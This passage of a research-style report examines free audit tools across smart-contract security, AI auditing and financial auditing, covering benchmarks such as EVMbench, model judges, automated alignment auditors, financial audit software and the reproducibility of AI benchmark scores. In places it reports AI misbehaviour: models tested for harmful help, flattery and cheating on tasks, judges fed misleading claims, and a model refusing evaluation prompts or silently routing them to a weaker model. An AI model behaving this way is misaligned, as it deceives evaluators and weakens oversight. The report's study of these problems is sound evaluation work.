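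People who face such lists start to skip warnings. Abdelaziz and colleagues also surveyed 150 developers and auditors. A third gave false positives as a reason for ignoring warnings, and 19 percent blamed unclear explanations. In a survey of 49 practitioners by Chaliasos and colleagues, developers cared more about missed flaws because they wanted reassurance that their product was safe, while auditors cared more about false alarms because they had to check them. A free tool that suits developers may therefore frustrate the auditor who comes in later.

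Often the tool lacks context rather than accuracy. In the programming language that most of these contracts use, letting a stranger choose which item in a list to read is sometimes a serious mistake. At other times it is harmless, because the program cancels the transaction if the item does not exist. The code can look the same in both cases, and whether cancelling is the right response depends on what the designers intended, which may not be written down. Britain's accessibility monitors have a milder version of the problem. They check each flagged issue by hand to make sure it isn't just a best-practice suggestion, according to *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021*.

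### What AI audit tools leave uncovered

Unlike contract analysers, auditors of AI systems often don't have the code, and few tools help with that. Ojewale and colleagues sorted the 390 tools in their catalogue into seven stages of an audit: discovering harms, setting standards, gaining access to the system, collecting data, analysing performance, communicating results, and advocating for change.

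Nearly 200 of the tools dealt with standards and about 120 with analysing performance. Only about a dozen gave auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, a similar number supported advocacy, and two helped auditors communicate their findings. The count doesn't measure quality, and one good tool might be enough for a stage. But the 35 practitioners, from 24 organisations, described the same gaps. One wished for "something to force people to give me their data".

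Ownership differed between stages too. For-profit companies had built three quarters of the access tools, and only a quarter of those tools were open source. Among tools for collecting data from outside the system, for instance by recording what a website shows different users, about three quarters were open source. So an auditor who wants a free and independent tool mostly has to work from outside. A journalist in the study thought outside analysis could reveal more than a guided view from within, but complained that the software breaks constantly and takes a lot of work to maintain.

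More software could fill some of these gaps. It can't make an unwilling company hand over data, and the practitioners wanted rules that would require disclosure.

### Experts miss things too

All these comparisons treat the expert as the standard, but experts who examine the same system can produce very different lists of flaws. In a public audit contest that ended in November 2026, 896 researchers submitted findings on the same code for a share of $50,000. *Shuttle* (2026), a paper about one of the entries, reports that the organisers confirmed 72 distinct flaws of high or medium severity. Only 13 of the 896 researchers reported one of the worst, which let any trader drain between 14 and 34 percent of the value of other people's deposits within ten transactions.

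The entrant with the second-highest count of high- and medium-severity flaws found 34 of the 72, so at most one of the 896 participants found more than half. Some of this variation comes from effort. Many people spend only a few hours on such contests, whereas the Trail of Bits audits took a median of four person-weeks and usually had several authors. Even so, a client who hired one of these researchers at random would very probably have received a report that omitted the flaw only 13 of them noticed.

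This changes how to test a tool fairly, because a tool that finds half of the known flaws does poorly against the combined findings of 896 people but very well against those of any one person. The second-place entry was mostly software.

### Can the judgment become software?

Traditional analysers look for patterns specified in advance. An AI agent can instead read the whole program, infer what it is supposed to do and look for ways to break it, which is much closer to what an auditor does. In February 2026, OpenAI released EVMbench with the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. It tests agents on 120 flaws that human contestants had found in 40 earlier audits. The best agent detected 45.6 percent of them.

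In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reran the test with 26 combinations of model and supporting software, and the best scored 47.5 percent. Most of the 40 audits were old enough for the models to have seen the answers in training, so the researchers added 22 real attacks from after the models' release. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that they could score, so memory cannot explain all of its success. But the rankings changed a good deal, with one set-up falling from second on the old flaws to last on the new ones, so a buyer could not have relied on the benchmark to choose an agent.

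In one of the 40 projects, all 26 set-ups missed both flaws. The report by Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest agent overall, also listed the faulty mechanism as secure. A conventional scanner would have reported nothing about it, but a client could easily mistake the agent's statement for an auditor's conclusion.

Detection scores rose quickly after that. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, on the same 120 flaws. The model found 79 without added "skills" and 97, or 81 percent, with access to 83 of them. A skill is a packaged set of instructions, checklists and reference notes that an agent uses to do a job, so some of an expert's judgment can be written down and copied for free.

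The same skills did little for other models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 62 flaws to 64, and an agent running on the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Pro found two or three fewer with the skills than without them, whichever harness it ran in. Written expertise apparently helps only an agent that can tell when to apply it. The GPT-5.5 agent also reported 196 findings that matched nothing on the list. Some may be real flaws that the human contestants missed, but an auditor would still have to check them all, about five per project.

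EVMbench does not penalise false alarms, but a live contest penalises them indirectly, because the organisers reject invalid submissions. The AI workflow in *Shuttle* submitted 84 findings to the November contest, and the organisers accepted 78. It found six of the eight most severe flaws, tying for first place on that count, and finished third overall. On a separate set of 13 projects, a scan cost about $5 in model fees.

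This is the strongest evidence so far that software can do the searching part of an expert's work. Before submitting, the entrants removed findings outside the contest's rules, merged duplicates and verified each remaining flaw with a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack. The paper treats that filtering as outside its scope, so the 93 percent acceptance rate reflects the whole process, not just the scanner. A proof of concept replaces an opinion about a flaw with a test that anyone can rerun. This works best when the failure is obvious, such as money leaving an account, and it is harder to imagine a proof of concept for a claim that an AI model gives biased advice.

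Trail of Bits now uses agents in its own audits. Guido, who runs the company, writes in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* that AI is the first to find about 20 percent of the bugs the firm reports to clients, and that on suitable projects its auditors went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200. He has an interest in impressive numbers, but a human auditor still validates every bug. The firm publishes many of its skills and keeps others in an internal collection, which has more than 20 packages for particular types of flaw. The private detectors in its 2019 copy of Slither served much the same purpose. The private collection is still a library of specific things to look for, but it now includes reasoning that used to exist only in an auditor's head.

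### How well do model judges agree with people?

An agent's report has to be read, and a model can do that too. A model judge is an AI model that scores or classifies another system's output. Harnesses already use model judges, which are cheap enough to run on all of the output.

The judges do very well when they have an answer key. Peng and colleagues gave three judges 120 reports that described a known flaw correctly with small changes, and all three accepted every one. Of 120 reports that described the flaw wrongly, the oldest judge accepted three and the newer two accepted one each. When the researchers added text claiming that a wrong report was correct, as an auditee might well do, the oldest judge accepted four of 120.

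Agreement is also high on other well-defined questions. People who rechecked a sample of verdicts in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) confirmed 261 of 272, and the 11 errors were small differences of degree. In *Hippo* (2026), a judge decided whether an agent had completed a web task properly or by luck. It matched the human verdict in 94 percent of 194 cases, but in only 85 percent of those that involved a map site. A high average can therefore hide lower agreement on the tasks a particular client cares about.

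Raw agreement can mislead, because two judges who both say "pass" most of the time will often agree by accident. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) tested judges on difficult requests, such as ones where important information was missing. The judges agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84 percent of 50 responses. Chance alone would have produced about 45 percent, so kappa was 0.71, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with each other at 0.95. The judges tended to reward answers that added caveats and then gave a definite answer, in cases where the human raters thought the model should have asked a question or declined to answer. This matters for auditing because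 an auditor also has to recognise when the evidence is too thin for a conclusion.

The choice of judge can change a tool's main result. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for faults in AI benchmarks. Experts already knew of 24 faults in one benchmark. The system was credited with identifying 17, 19 or 20 of them exactly, depending on which of three models did the judging.

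Two runs of one model can also agree and both be wrong. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-luna reviewed 73 sets of pass-fail checks twice, and the two reviews agreed on 91 percent of items. One frequent objection was that a check demanded more than the stated requirement. Three people who had not seen the model's verdicts then reviewed a sample that included 11 of these objections, and they upheld none of the 11. One of the three had helped write the checks, so the panel was not neutral. The paper reports the exercise as an AI audit and "not as a human sign-off".

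### Automated alignment auditors

Petri automates more of the process by having one AI model, the auditor, probe another, after which a judge scores the conversation. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a typical set-up. A person writes a short brief, for example to find out whether the model will help with a harmful request disguised as role-play. The auditor invents a new scenario and tries it. The judge scores the worst behaviour from 1, a clear refusal, to 10, detailed practical help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so a blind spot in that model could have affected both the questions and the scoring.

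The scores depend on more than the model under test. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the behaviour an automated auditor elicits can change with the background material it receives. Three judges from different companies scored the same conversations for behaviours such as flattery and cheating on tasks. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle three judges and ranked scores, ranged from 0.63 to 0.75. That is good enough to compare groups of conversations, but the score for any single conversation is still open to dispute. In some combinations the auditor model refused to carry out the test, which left gaps in the comparison.

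Human review is an imperfect check on these judges. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports that a human reviewer and one of the judges agreed on 7 of 10 conversations, and attributes at least one disagreement to the reviewer misreading the instructions. Checking ten cases per judge could expose a badly faulty judge but could not give a precise error rate.

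None of these agreement figures counts missed behaviour. A judge sees only the conversations that the auditor started, so if the auditor never tries the situation in which a model misbehaves, every judge will agree that there was no misbehaviour in the record. Measuring misses would require planting known bad behaviour in models, as the Government Digital Service planted its barriers.

### What is left for the person who signs?

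If agents can search, and judges can sort much of what they find, the signatory's work shifts to directing the search and checking the findings. Guido expects clients to stop asking how many hours an auditor spent and to ask instead whether the auditor knew "where to point the agents and which findings are real". Directing the agents well can make a large difference. Peng and colleagues cite an EVMbench experiment in which hints raised an agent's success at exploiting flaws from 65 to 96 percent.

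The signatory also has to decide what a clean result means. Let p be the chance, before any testing, that a contract contains a serious flaw, and d the chance that the search would find it. Assume that the auditor has already weeded out the false alarms. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a flaw is still there is:

P(flaw, given a clean search) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 50 percent. If d is 75 percent, the share of severe flaws that the AI workflow found in the November contest, a clean search leaves a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw. If the contract is unusual and the true d is only 40 percent, the chance is about 38 percent.

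No benchmark gives p or d for the system under audit, so the auditor has to estimate them from the quality of the developers' work, how similar the code is to code where the tool has succeeded, and what the tool could not reach. A future agent may estimate them better than people do, but it could not be held liable for a wrong estimate. A client who wants someone to be accountable for the conclusion would still need a person or firm to sign it.

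## Has better software made financial audits better?

Auditors have long used software, and an audit firm still signs every opinion, so financial auditing should show whether cheaper testing improves audits. It probably does, but the evidence is limited. A large US study links audit firms' hiring of AI specialists to fewer faulty accounts among their clients. But when the British regulator looked at six of the largest firms, none was formally measuring how its tools affected audit quality.

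### What the software does

A journal entry records one transaction or adjustment in a company's books. Auditors traditionally tested a sample of entries, which is likely to miss rare problems. If 20 of 100,000 entries are fraudulent, a random sample of 60 has about a 1.2 percent chance of including any of them. Software can check all 100,000, which is called a full-population test.

The simplest tools filter accounting entries, for example to list every one that a senior manager posted by hand. Others match records that should agree, such as an order, an invoice and a payment. Outlier detection software works out what the company's usual entries look like and lists the ones that differ most, without a preset rule. Some firms now use machine learning to do this for every journal entry or sale, according to the *Thematic Review* (2025), a study of audit tools by Britain's audit regulator,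 the Financial Reporting Council.

Most tools have been less advanced than that. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) includes a staff analysis of the tools at six large US firms. In 2023, 90 percent of the tools displayed, summarised, tabulated or modelled data, and fewer than 7 percent used AI, blockchain technology or software that automates routine office tasks. Auditors used this kind of data analysis mainly to identify risks, and less often as evidence that the accounts were right.

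### Which of 400 flagged entries matter?

Suppose a tool checks a company's 100,000 journal entries for the year and flags 400. The auditor sorts the flagged entries by cause.

| Entries | Why the tool flagged them | What the auditor finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Posted on a Sunday | A scheduled program records wear on machinery | Check the program and a few entries |
| 90 | Round amounts | Estimates of bills that had not yet arrived | Compare with the bills that came later |
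| 40 | No second approval | Correct amounts, but a clerk skipped a required step | Report a weak control |
| 20 | Sale recorded before the goods shipped | $150,000 each, all shipped after the year ended | $3 million of sales in the wrong year |

If investors would care about any error above $2.5 million, none of the 20 late shipments matters alone, but together they do. An auditor who checked them one at a time could have cleared every one. The auditor also needs to know why it happened, because confusion in the warehouse is a different problem from a sales manager chasing a bonus. Under US standards, management's answers alone are not sufficient evidence of the cause.

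Checking 400 entries at half an hour each would take 200 hours, so sorting them into groups first saves a lot of time. But if the auditor clears all 250 routine entries after checking a few, a false entry posted by hand on a Sunday could go unnoticed among them.

The other 99,600 entries have passed only the tests that the auditor chose. A fraudulent entry for an ordinary amount, made during normal working hours, might meet none of the criteria. A manager who knows the criteria can avoid them, which is one reason auditors vary some of their procedures. A full-population test also covers only what is in the books, so it can't flag a debt that the company never recorded.

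### Checks that outsiders can run

Investors can't download most of this software. The six US firms developed about three quarters of their tools themselves and bought the rest. The average number of tools per firm rose from about 13 in 2018 to 18 in 2023, while smaller firms reported about six each. The FRC found that audit teams also write custom tests for individual clients in Python and R. Both programming languages are free, but the tests and the client's data stay inside the firm.

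Outsiders have free tools for checking the accounts that companies publish. US public companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each figure so that a computer can tell revenue from debt. Arelle, an open-source program, checks whether a filing follows the format's rules. It can also run free data-quality rules published by XBRL US, a non-profit, which catch mistakes such as a negative number for something that cannot be negative, or a balance sheet whose two sides differ. A company can run these checks before it files, and anyone can run them afterwards.

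This is the closest thing in financial reporting to a free security scanner. Its checks are useful to anyone who analyzes thousands of filings by computer, but they are little help in judging the audit. The $3 million of early sales in the example above would pass every check, because the figures would be correctly labelled and still add up. Even a sharp fall in labelling errors would mainly show that companies had fixed their labels. An outsider would need the journal entries and shipping records to find the early sales, and companies do not publish those.

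Professional investors run their own software on published accounts too. An investor group suggested that the PCAOB consider requiring auditors to use some of the same kinds of tools. The board replied that requiring any technology was outside the scope of its project.

### Do audit firms with more AI staff have fewer faulty accounts?

In the largest study of the question, *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk et al. (2022) used online career profiles to count the AI specialists at 36 US audit firms from 2010 to 2019. They then looked at how often those firms' clients had to issue a restatement, a correction to accounts already published.

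The study covers about 20,000 sets of annual accounts from 2010 to 2017, which left time for errors to come to light. It compares clients whose auditors had added many AI specialists over the previous three years with clients whose auditors had added few. The calculation adjusts for the year, the client's industry, and many of the client's own features, such as its size, growth and debt. In simplified form, the result is:

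chance of a restatement = baseline − 0.050 × growth in the auditor's AI share + other factors

Growth here is measured in standard deviations, which show how much the audit firms typically differed. The result is a reduction of five percentage points, not 5 percent as Fedyk et al. describe it, because the equation predicts the probability of a restatement. About 14 percent of accounts later needed a restatement, so one standard deviation more growth corresponds to a fall from 14 percent to about 9 percent. For the most serious restatements, the fall was 1.4 percentage points from an average of about 3 percent.

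That is a surprisingly large effect for a small amount of hiring. One standard deviation was 0.07 percent of staff, or 35 extra specialists in a firm of 50,000. The effect could still be real, because a central team can build a tool that every audit uses. The researchers interviewed 17 partners at the eight largest firms, who said their firms worked this way. The data fit that account, since firm-wide AI hiring predicted restatements much better than AI hiring at the office that did the audit.

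Audit firms that hired more AI staff might also have been improving in other ways. Fedyk et al. found that the effect barely changed when they accounted for the firms' hiring of software engineers and ordinary data analysts, and the clients' own AI hiring made almost no difference. The effect was also larger for older clients, which tend to have more data to analyse. These checks make a general technology boom a less likely explanation, but the pattern would look much the same if firms had improved their training while hiring AI specialists.

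The study's margins of error are also probably too narrow. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC carried out about 80 percent of the audits, and all of a firm's clients in a given year share the same figure for its AI hiring, so the sample is effectively smaller than the number of audits suggests. The margins of error allow for repeated observations of the same client, but not for other things that clients of the same audit firm have in common.

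The researchers found no link between AI hiring and three other measures of audit quality: the accounting adjustments that often accompany manipulated profits, the time taken to finish an audit, and mistaken judgments about whether a client would survive. Restatements are a well-regarded measure, but they require someone to find the error and the company to correct it. A fall in restatements could therefore mean that auditors caught more errors before publication, or that fewer of the remaining errors were found and corrected. Better software could even increase restatements at first by exposing last year's mistakes.

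The study is good evidence that something improved at the firms that invested in AI, but weaker evidence that the software caused the improvement. It counts specialists rather than the tools used on each audit, and its data end before the current generation of AI models.

### What the firms measure

An audit firm could study this more directly, because it knows which teams used which tools. In 2024 the FRC asked BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC how they approved and monitored their audit software. The firms tracked how many teams used their more popular tools, mainly to manage software licences, and one compared usage with targets. None had a formal process for measuring how the tools affected audit quality, although some looked at tools when investigating the causes of a poor audit.

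All six firms did test tools before releasing them, for instance by comparing a tool's output with the expected answer. Such a test can show that the software finds every sale with a late shipping date, but not whether auditors then follow up on those sales. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the approval form itself. Others said they covered limitations in training and guidance. Some older tools had never gone through the formal approval process.

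The review covered procedures and a small sample of tools, so it does not show whether the software improved audits. The firms may have started measuring this since. The regulator was still optimistic, saying in AI guidance published at the same time that such tools had "significant potential to enhance audit quality" (FRC, 2025).

In the United States, the six largest audit firms' inspection results improved in 2026 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Software may have contributed. To find out, inspectors would need to compare similar audits done with and without a particular tool, and allow for the possibility that firms use their best tools on their most difficult clients.

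### Too little trust, or too much

Auditors can lose the benefit of a good tool by not relying on it. Norwegian auditors in a survey cited by the PCAOB used data analysis mainly to supplement other evidence. In another survey, auditors reported running tests both with and without it. Several surveys found that auditors were unsure whether inspectors would accept the software's results, so they protected themselves by doing the work twice, which used up the time the software should have saved.

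Other auditors trusted the output too much. US inspectors found that some auditors had not properly evaluated the company's data before analysing it, or had not properly followed up on items the analysis identified. The PCAOB's investor advisers also worried about data from the company. A program that checks every shipping date will still give wrong results if the dates are false.

Experiments suggest that presentation and incentives both affect auditors' judgment. Fedyk et al. cite Rose and colleagues (2017), who found that visual displays of large data sets affected how auditors evaluated evidence. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues (2023) found that false alarms and consistent rewards for scepticism had opposing effects on whether auditors took sceptical action. The effect of false alarms fits the behaviour of the contract developers who ignored warnings because so many were false. The PCAOB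 cautions that several of the experiments it cites, including the 2023 study, rest on hypothetical choices and may not carry over to real audits. Such experiments can help a firm design its training, but they don't show how often auditors misuse software in practice.

### What the US rules leave open

The PCAOB wrote its new rules partly to reduce auditors' uncertainty. The rules do not require auditors to use software, but they give auditors who use it some specific duties beyond following up on flagged items.

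When outside information reaches the auditor through the client, such as an electronic order from a customer, the client could have changed it. The auditor must therefore learn how the client received and processed the information, and then test that process or the controls over it. The auditor may also use one test for two purposes, but only if it achieves both. For example, a program might count payments to new suppliers to look for risks, and also match every payment to an order and an invoice.

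The auditor still chooses the criteria, decides whether to investigate flagged items one by one or in groups, and judges when the evidence is enough. But the PCAOB kept the requirement that, for a serious risk, the auditor must test individual items and not just compare totals with expected amounts.

CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* reports that the PCAOB is asking how to update its standards for AI and is setting up a way for auditors to consult it on new questions. In *PCAOB's Logothetis*, Hood (2026) reports that PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis expects AI to strengthen accounting but do only part of an auditor's job.

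### Who gets the savings?

An audit firm that spends less on testing can use the savings to audit more carefully, increase its profit or lower its fee. Clients can press for the lower fee, as happened in a dispute that became public in February 2026. KPMG International, which coordinates the KPMG network, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor if it refused. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) cites people familiar with the talks for this account.

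Public filings confirm that the fee fell, from $416,000 to $357,000 for the 2025 accounts, or about 14 percent, according to TechSpot's *KPMG asked its own auditor for a discount, citing AI "efficiencies"*. KPMG had also argued that its accounts were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well, so AI may explain only part of the cut. Grant Thornton replied that good audits "rely heavily on expert human judgment" and that its fees reflected this (Balakrishnan, 2026, *KPMG pushed its own auditor for cheaper fees citing AI*).

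Whether such a cut harms the audit depends on how much work the software saved. Suppose a $400,000 fee pays for 2,000 hours at $200 each, with 1,200 spent on routine testing and 800 on judgment. The client demands 15 percent off, or $60,000. If software saves 300 hours of testing, the savings cover the discount and the auditor can keep all 800 hours of judgment. If it saves only 100 hours, the remaining $40,000 has to come from the auditor's profit or from cutting 200 of the 800 hours of judgment. The discount is the same in both cases, so the client can't tell from the fee whether judgment was cut.

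Clients had received some of the savings before this dispute. Fedyk et al. found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of AI staff predicted 2.1 percent lower audit fees after three years. After four years, it predicted 11.8 percent fewer junior accounting staff and no significant change among managers and partners. Fees per employee rose, so the audit firms apparently kept part of the gain. Up to 2019, firms were saving on the people who did the routine work. That could still leave fewer people with the experience to make audit judgments later, because juniors become partners.

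By 2026 the cuts had also reached senior staff. KPMG's US firm announced in April that it would cut 10 percent of its audit partners. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG to Cut 10% of US Audit Partners to Reshape Practice* (2026) quotes the firm as aiming to match its team to "the power of our audit platform". KPMG had been encouraging partners to retire early for several years, so software is unlikely to be the only reason.

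### How far does this apply to free tools?

Most audit software is not free, but once a firm has built a tool, running it on another 100,000 entries costs little. The evidence on whether cheap testing helps auditors find errors should therefore apply reasonably well to free tools. The evidence is much less informative about whether free tools make auditors more willing to report what they find, because that depends on outsiders rerunning the tests, and in financial auditing outsiders lack both the data and the software.

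Free tools could also make fee disputes more common. KPMG is an audit firm itself, so it had a good idea of how much work software could save its auditor, while most clients have to guess. A client that can download the auditor's main tool and run it in an afternoon will know how little that part of the audit costs, and may struggle to see why the rest costs so much.

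## What have open test harnesses changed in AI evaluation?

Anyone can download an open test harness and buy access to the model, so someone who doubts a published AI score can often rerun the test, which an investor who doubts a financial audit can't do. This has made scores on short question-and-answer tests much easier to check. Scores for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, are harder to check because the settings chosen by whoever runs the test can change the score by tens of percentage points.

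### Inside a harness

An evaluation in Inspect, the British government's free harness, has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The tutorial in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* includes a "capture the flag" test, in which a model must search a sealed-off computer for a hidden string of text. The dataset holds the instructions, files and correct string for each challenge. The solver produces the answer. For a quiz, it can send each question to the model once, but for this test it is an agent scaffold, software that lets the model repeatedly reason, run a command and read the result. The scorer passes the answer if it contains the hidden string. Inspect saves the whole exchange in a log, and people can read every message and command in a viewer.

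The operator makes many choices before any of this runs. In the tutorial, the model can use a command line and the Python programming language, may exchange at most 30 messages, and gets three attempts. The number of attempts can transform a score. If a model has a chance p of finding the string on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

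A model with a hypothetical 40 percent chance of solving each task per attempt would score 40 percent with one attempt and 78 percent with three, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, since the model may learn from a failure or repeat it, but a score is still hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the model had.

The operator also chooses the prompt's wording, the scoring rule, how much the model reasons before it acts, and how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) it may use. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, allows a model at most one million tokens per problem and requires it to submit an answer after 660,000.

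### One model, several scores

A 2023 dispute shows how much a scoring rule can matter. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, which included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower on MMLU on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation code.

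Meta's researchers adapted the test creators' program, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D and takes the highest as its answer. Stanford's harness, HELM, has the model write a letter, so a model gets no credit if its most probable output is some other word. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, which at the time compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together.

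| Model | Test creators' code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by about eight points under the first rule and lost to it by four under the last. The rule that lowered LLaMA's score most raised the score of the weakest of the three models, so adding a constant to every score could not have corrected the ranking.

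Prompts and scoring details now matter less on simple tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and levels of randomness with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, a spread that could be due to chance on such a short test. The choice of scaffold matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, switching the scaffold changed scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

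The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the model's scores in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

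| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort changes scores by up to 45 points in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter. An evaluator who tested only one harness would therefore draw a conclusion about reasoning effort that doesn't hold in the other.

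ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses the standard harness to compare companies' models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own features. Neither column is the model's true score, though a customer who will use OpenAI's product probably cares more about the adapter score. When OpenAI complained about the standard harness in July 2026, ARC Prize replied that common settings kept comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. That is a good reason to keep it, although a common interface can still suit some models better than others. Since the Astra test, ARC Prize has reported the two conditions separately and labelled each result.

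### Can outsiders reproduce a company's score?

Outsiders can usually reproduce developers' scores on simple tests. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores with its independent runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it checked. This is evidence against large exaggerations, but the test has too few questions to detect small ones. With 198 questions and a score of 80 percent, the standard error, a measure of the typical random error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 2.8 percentage points. A gap has to exceed roughly 5.6 points to count as significant, so a company could gain four points from favourable settings without producing a significant difference.

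Some gaps are larger. Anthropic claimed 65 percent on GPQA-Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI averaged 55 percent over 16 runs, give or take three points. It blamed different settings but could not identify which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompt and temperature (the setting that controls randomness). Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) noted that outside researchers had measured 65.2 percent for Google's Gemini, while Google's paper reported 71.8. It also noted that many papers gave too little information about prompts for anyone to recreate them.

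The best-known failure to reproduce a score concerns o3, an OpenAI model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 could solve more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, when no other model managed more than about 2 percent. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that in Epoch AI's own tests, published the following April, the released model solved only about 10 percent. According to a news report carried by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound from a version with more computing power, and OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch AI's. The rerun therefore showed that the headline figure described a system customers could not buy, rather than that the figure was false.

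The gap was wider for OpenAI's smaller o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32 percent, obtained using a Python tool, with the 11 percent that Epoch AI measured using its own scaffold. Epoch AI published both lower results even though OpenAI had commissioned and paid for the core of the test, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges.

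Outsiders can't reproduce a score when the company keeps the test private. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement to track the scores in it over about a day. Astra's hallucination rate, meaning how often it invented facts, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8 to 78 percent and then rose to 83. Some changes favoured competitors, and OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, scaffold and run. That is plausible, given how sensitive scores are, but nobody outside OpenAI could determine which hallucination figure was right, because it came from an internal test. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report didn't even give the number of questions.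 For ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, an outside body had run the test and published its settings.

Even with a public test, an evaluator needs access to the right model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, this fallback happened every time. Such safeguards may be sensible for customers, but an outside evaluator who ignored the fallback would have published Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's.

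### Who finds the faults in a test?

Open code lets outsiders look for errors the test's owner missed. Hugging Face could explain the MMLU dispute because all three programs were public. The Decoder describes a later case in which an outside developer found that a misconfigured test environment had inflated the score of IQuest-Coder, a coding model.

Errors in a benchmark can go unnoticed when few people can inspect it, as FrontierMath shows. Its owner keeps nearly all the problems secret so that models can't train on the answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected version, having fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. OpenAI had been quoting FrontierMath scores since December 2024.

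Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, had 50 problems, and 19 of them were faulty. If each fault made the right answer count as wrong, a perfect model could have scored no more than 62 percent, though the true limit depends on what was wrong with each problem. After the corrections, Astra scored 97.6 percent. The old scores reflected mistakes in the answer key as well as how far AI was from mastering such mathematics.

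Publishing the problems might have helped more readers find these errors sooner, but it would have spoiled the test for later models. Epoch AI has made 12 problems public, enough to show outsiders what the questions look like but not to estimate the error rate in the rest. The review also suggests that an owner can now avoid part of this trade-off by using AI models to look for faults in a secret test and having a few mathematicians check what they flag.

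### Cheap to start, expensive to run

Free harnesses have made it easier for small evaluators to get started. Epoch AI, which depends mainly on grants and donations, credits Inspect with helping it build evaluations quickly and record their settings. It has also used Inspect's log viewer to publish many of the full answers from models it tests.

Governments use the same software. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, with the agent scaffold that comes with Inspect, a British tool. CAISI therefore did not have to build a harness. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out errors in its set-up, and it published its token budgets.

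Running the test can still be expensive. ARC Prize's standard run of Astra at maximum effort cost $26,098, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses. Evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs of a test like GPQA-Diamond, but Epoch AI cut this to four in one study to save money.

That study compared companies that host the same open models. Some hosts returned errors, cut answers short or enforced lower token limits than they advertised, and they handled a newly released model worse than an established one. Evaluators want to test models soon after release, when these faults are most common. A small group may therefore spend much of its budget finding out whether the model or the host caused a low score.

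### When everyone repeats the same mistake

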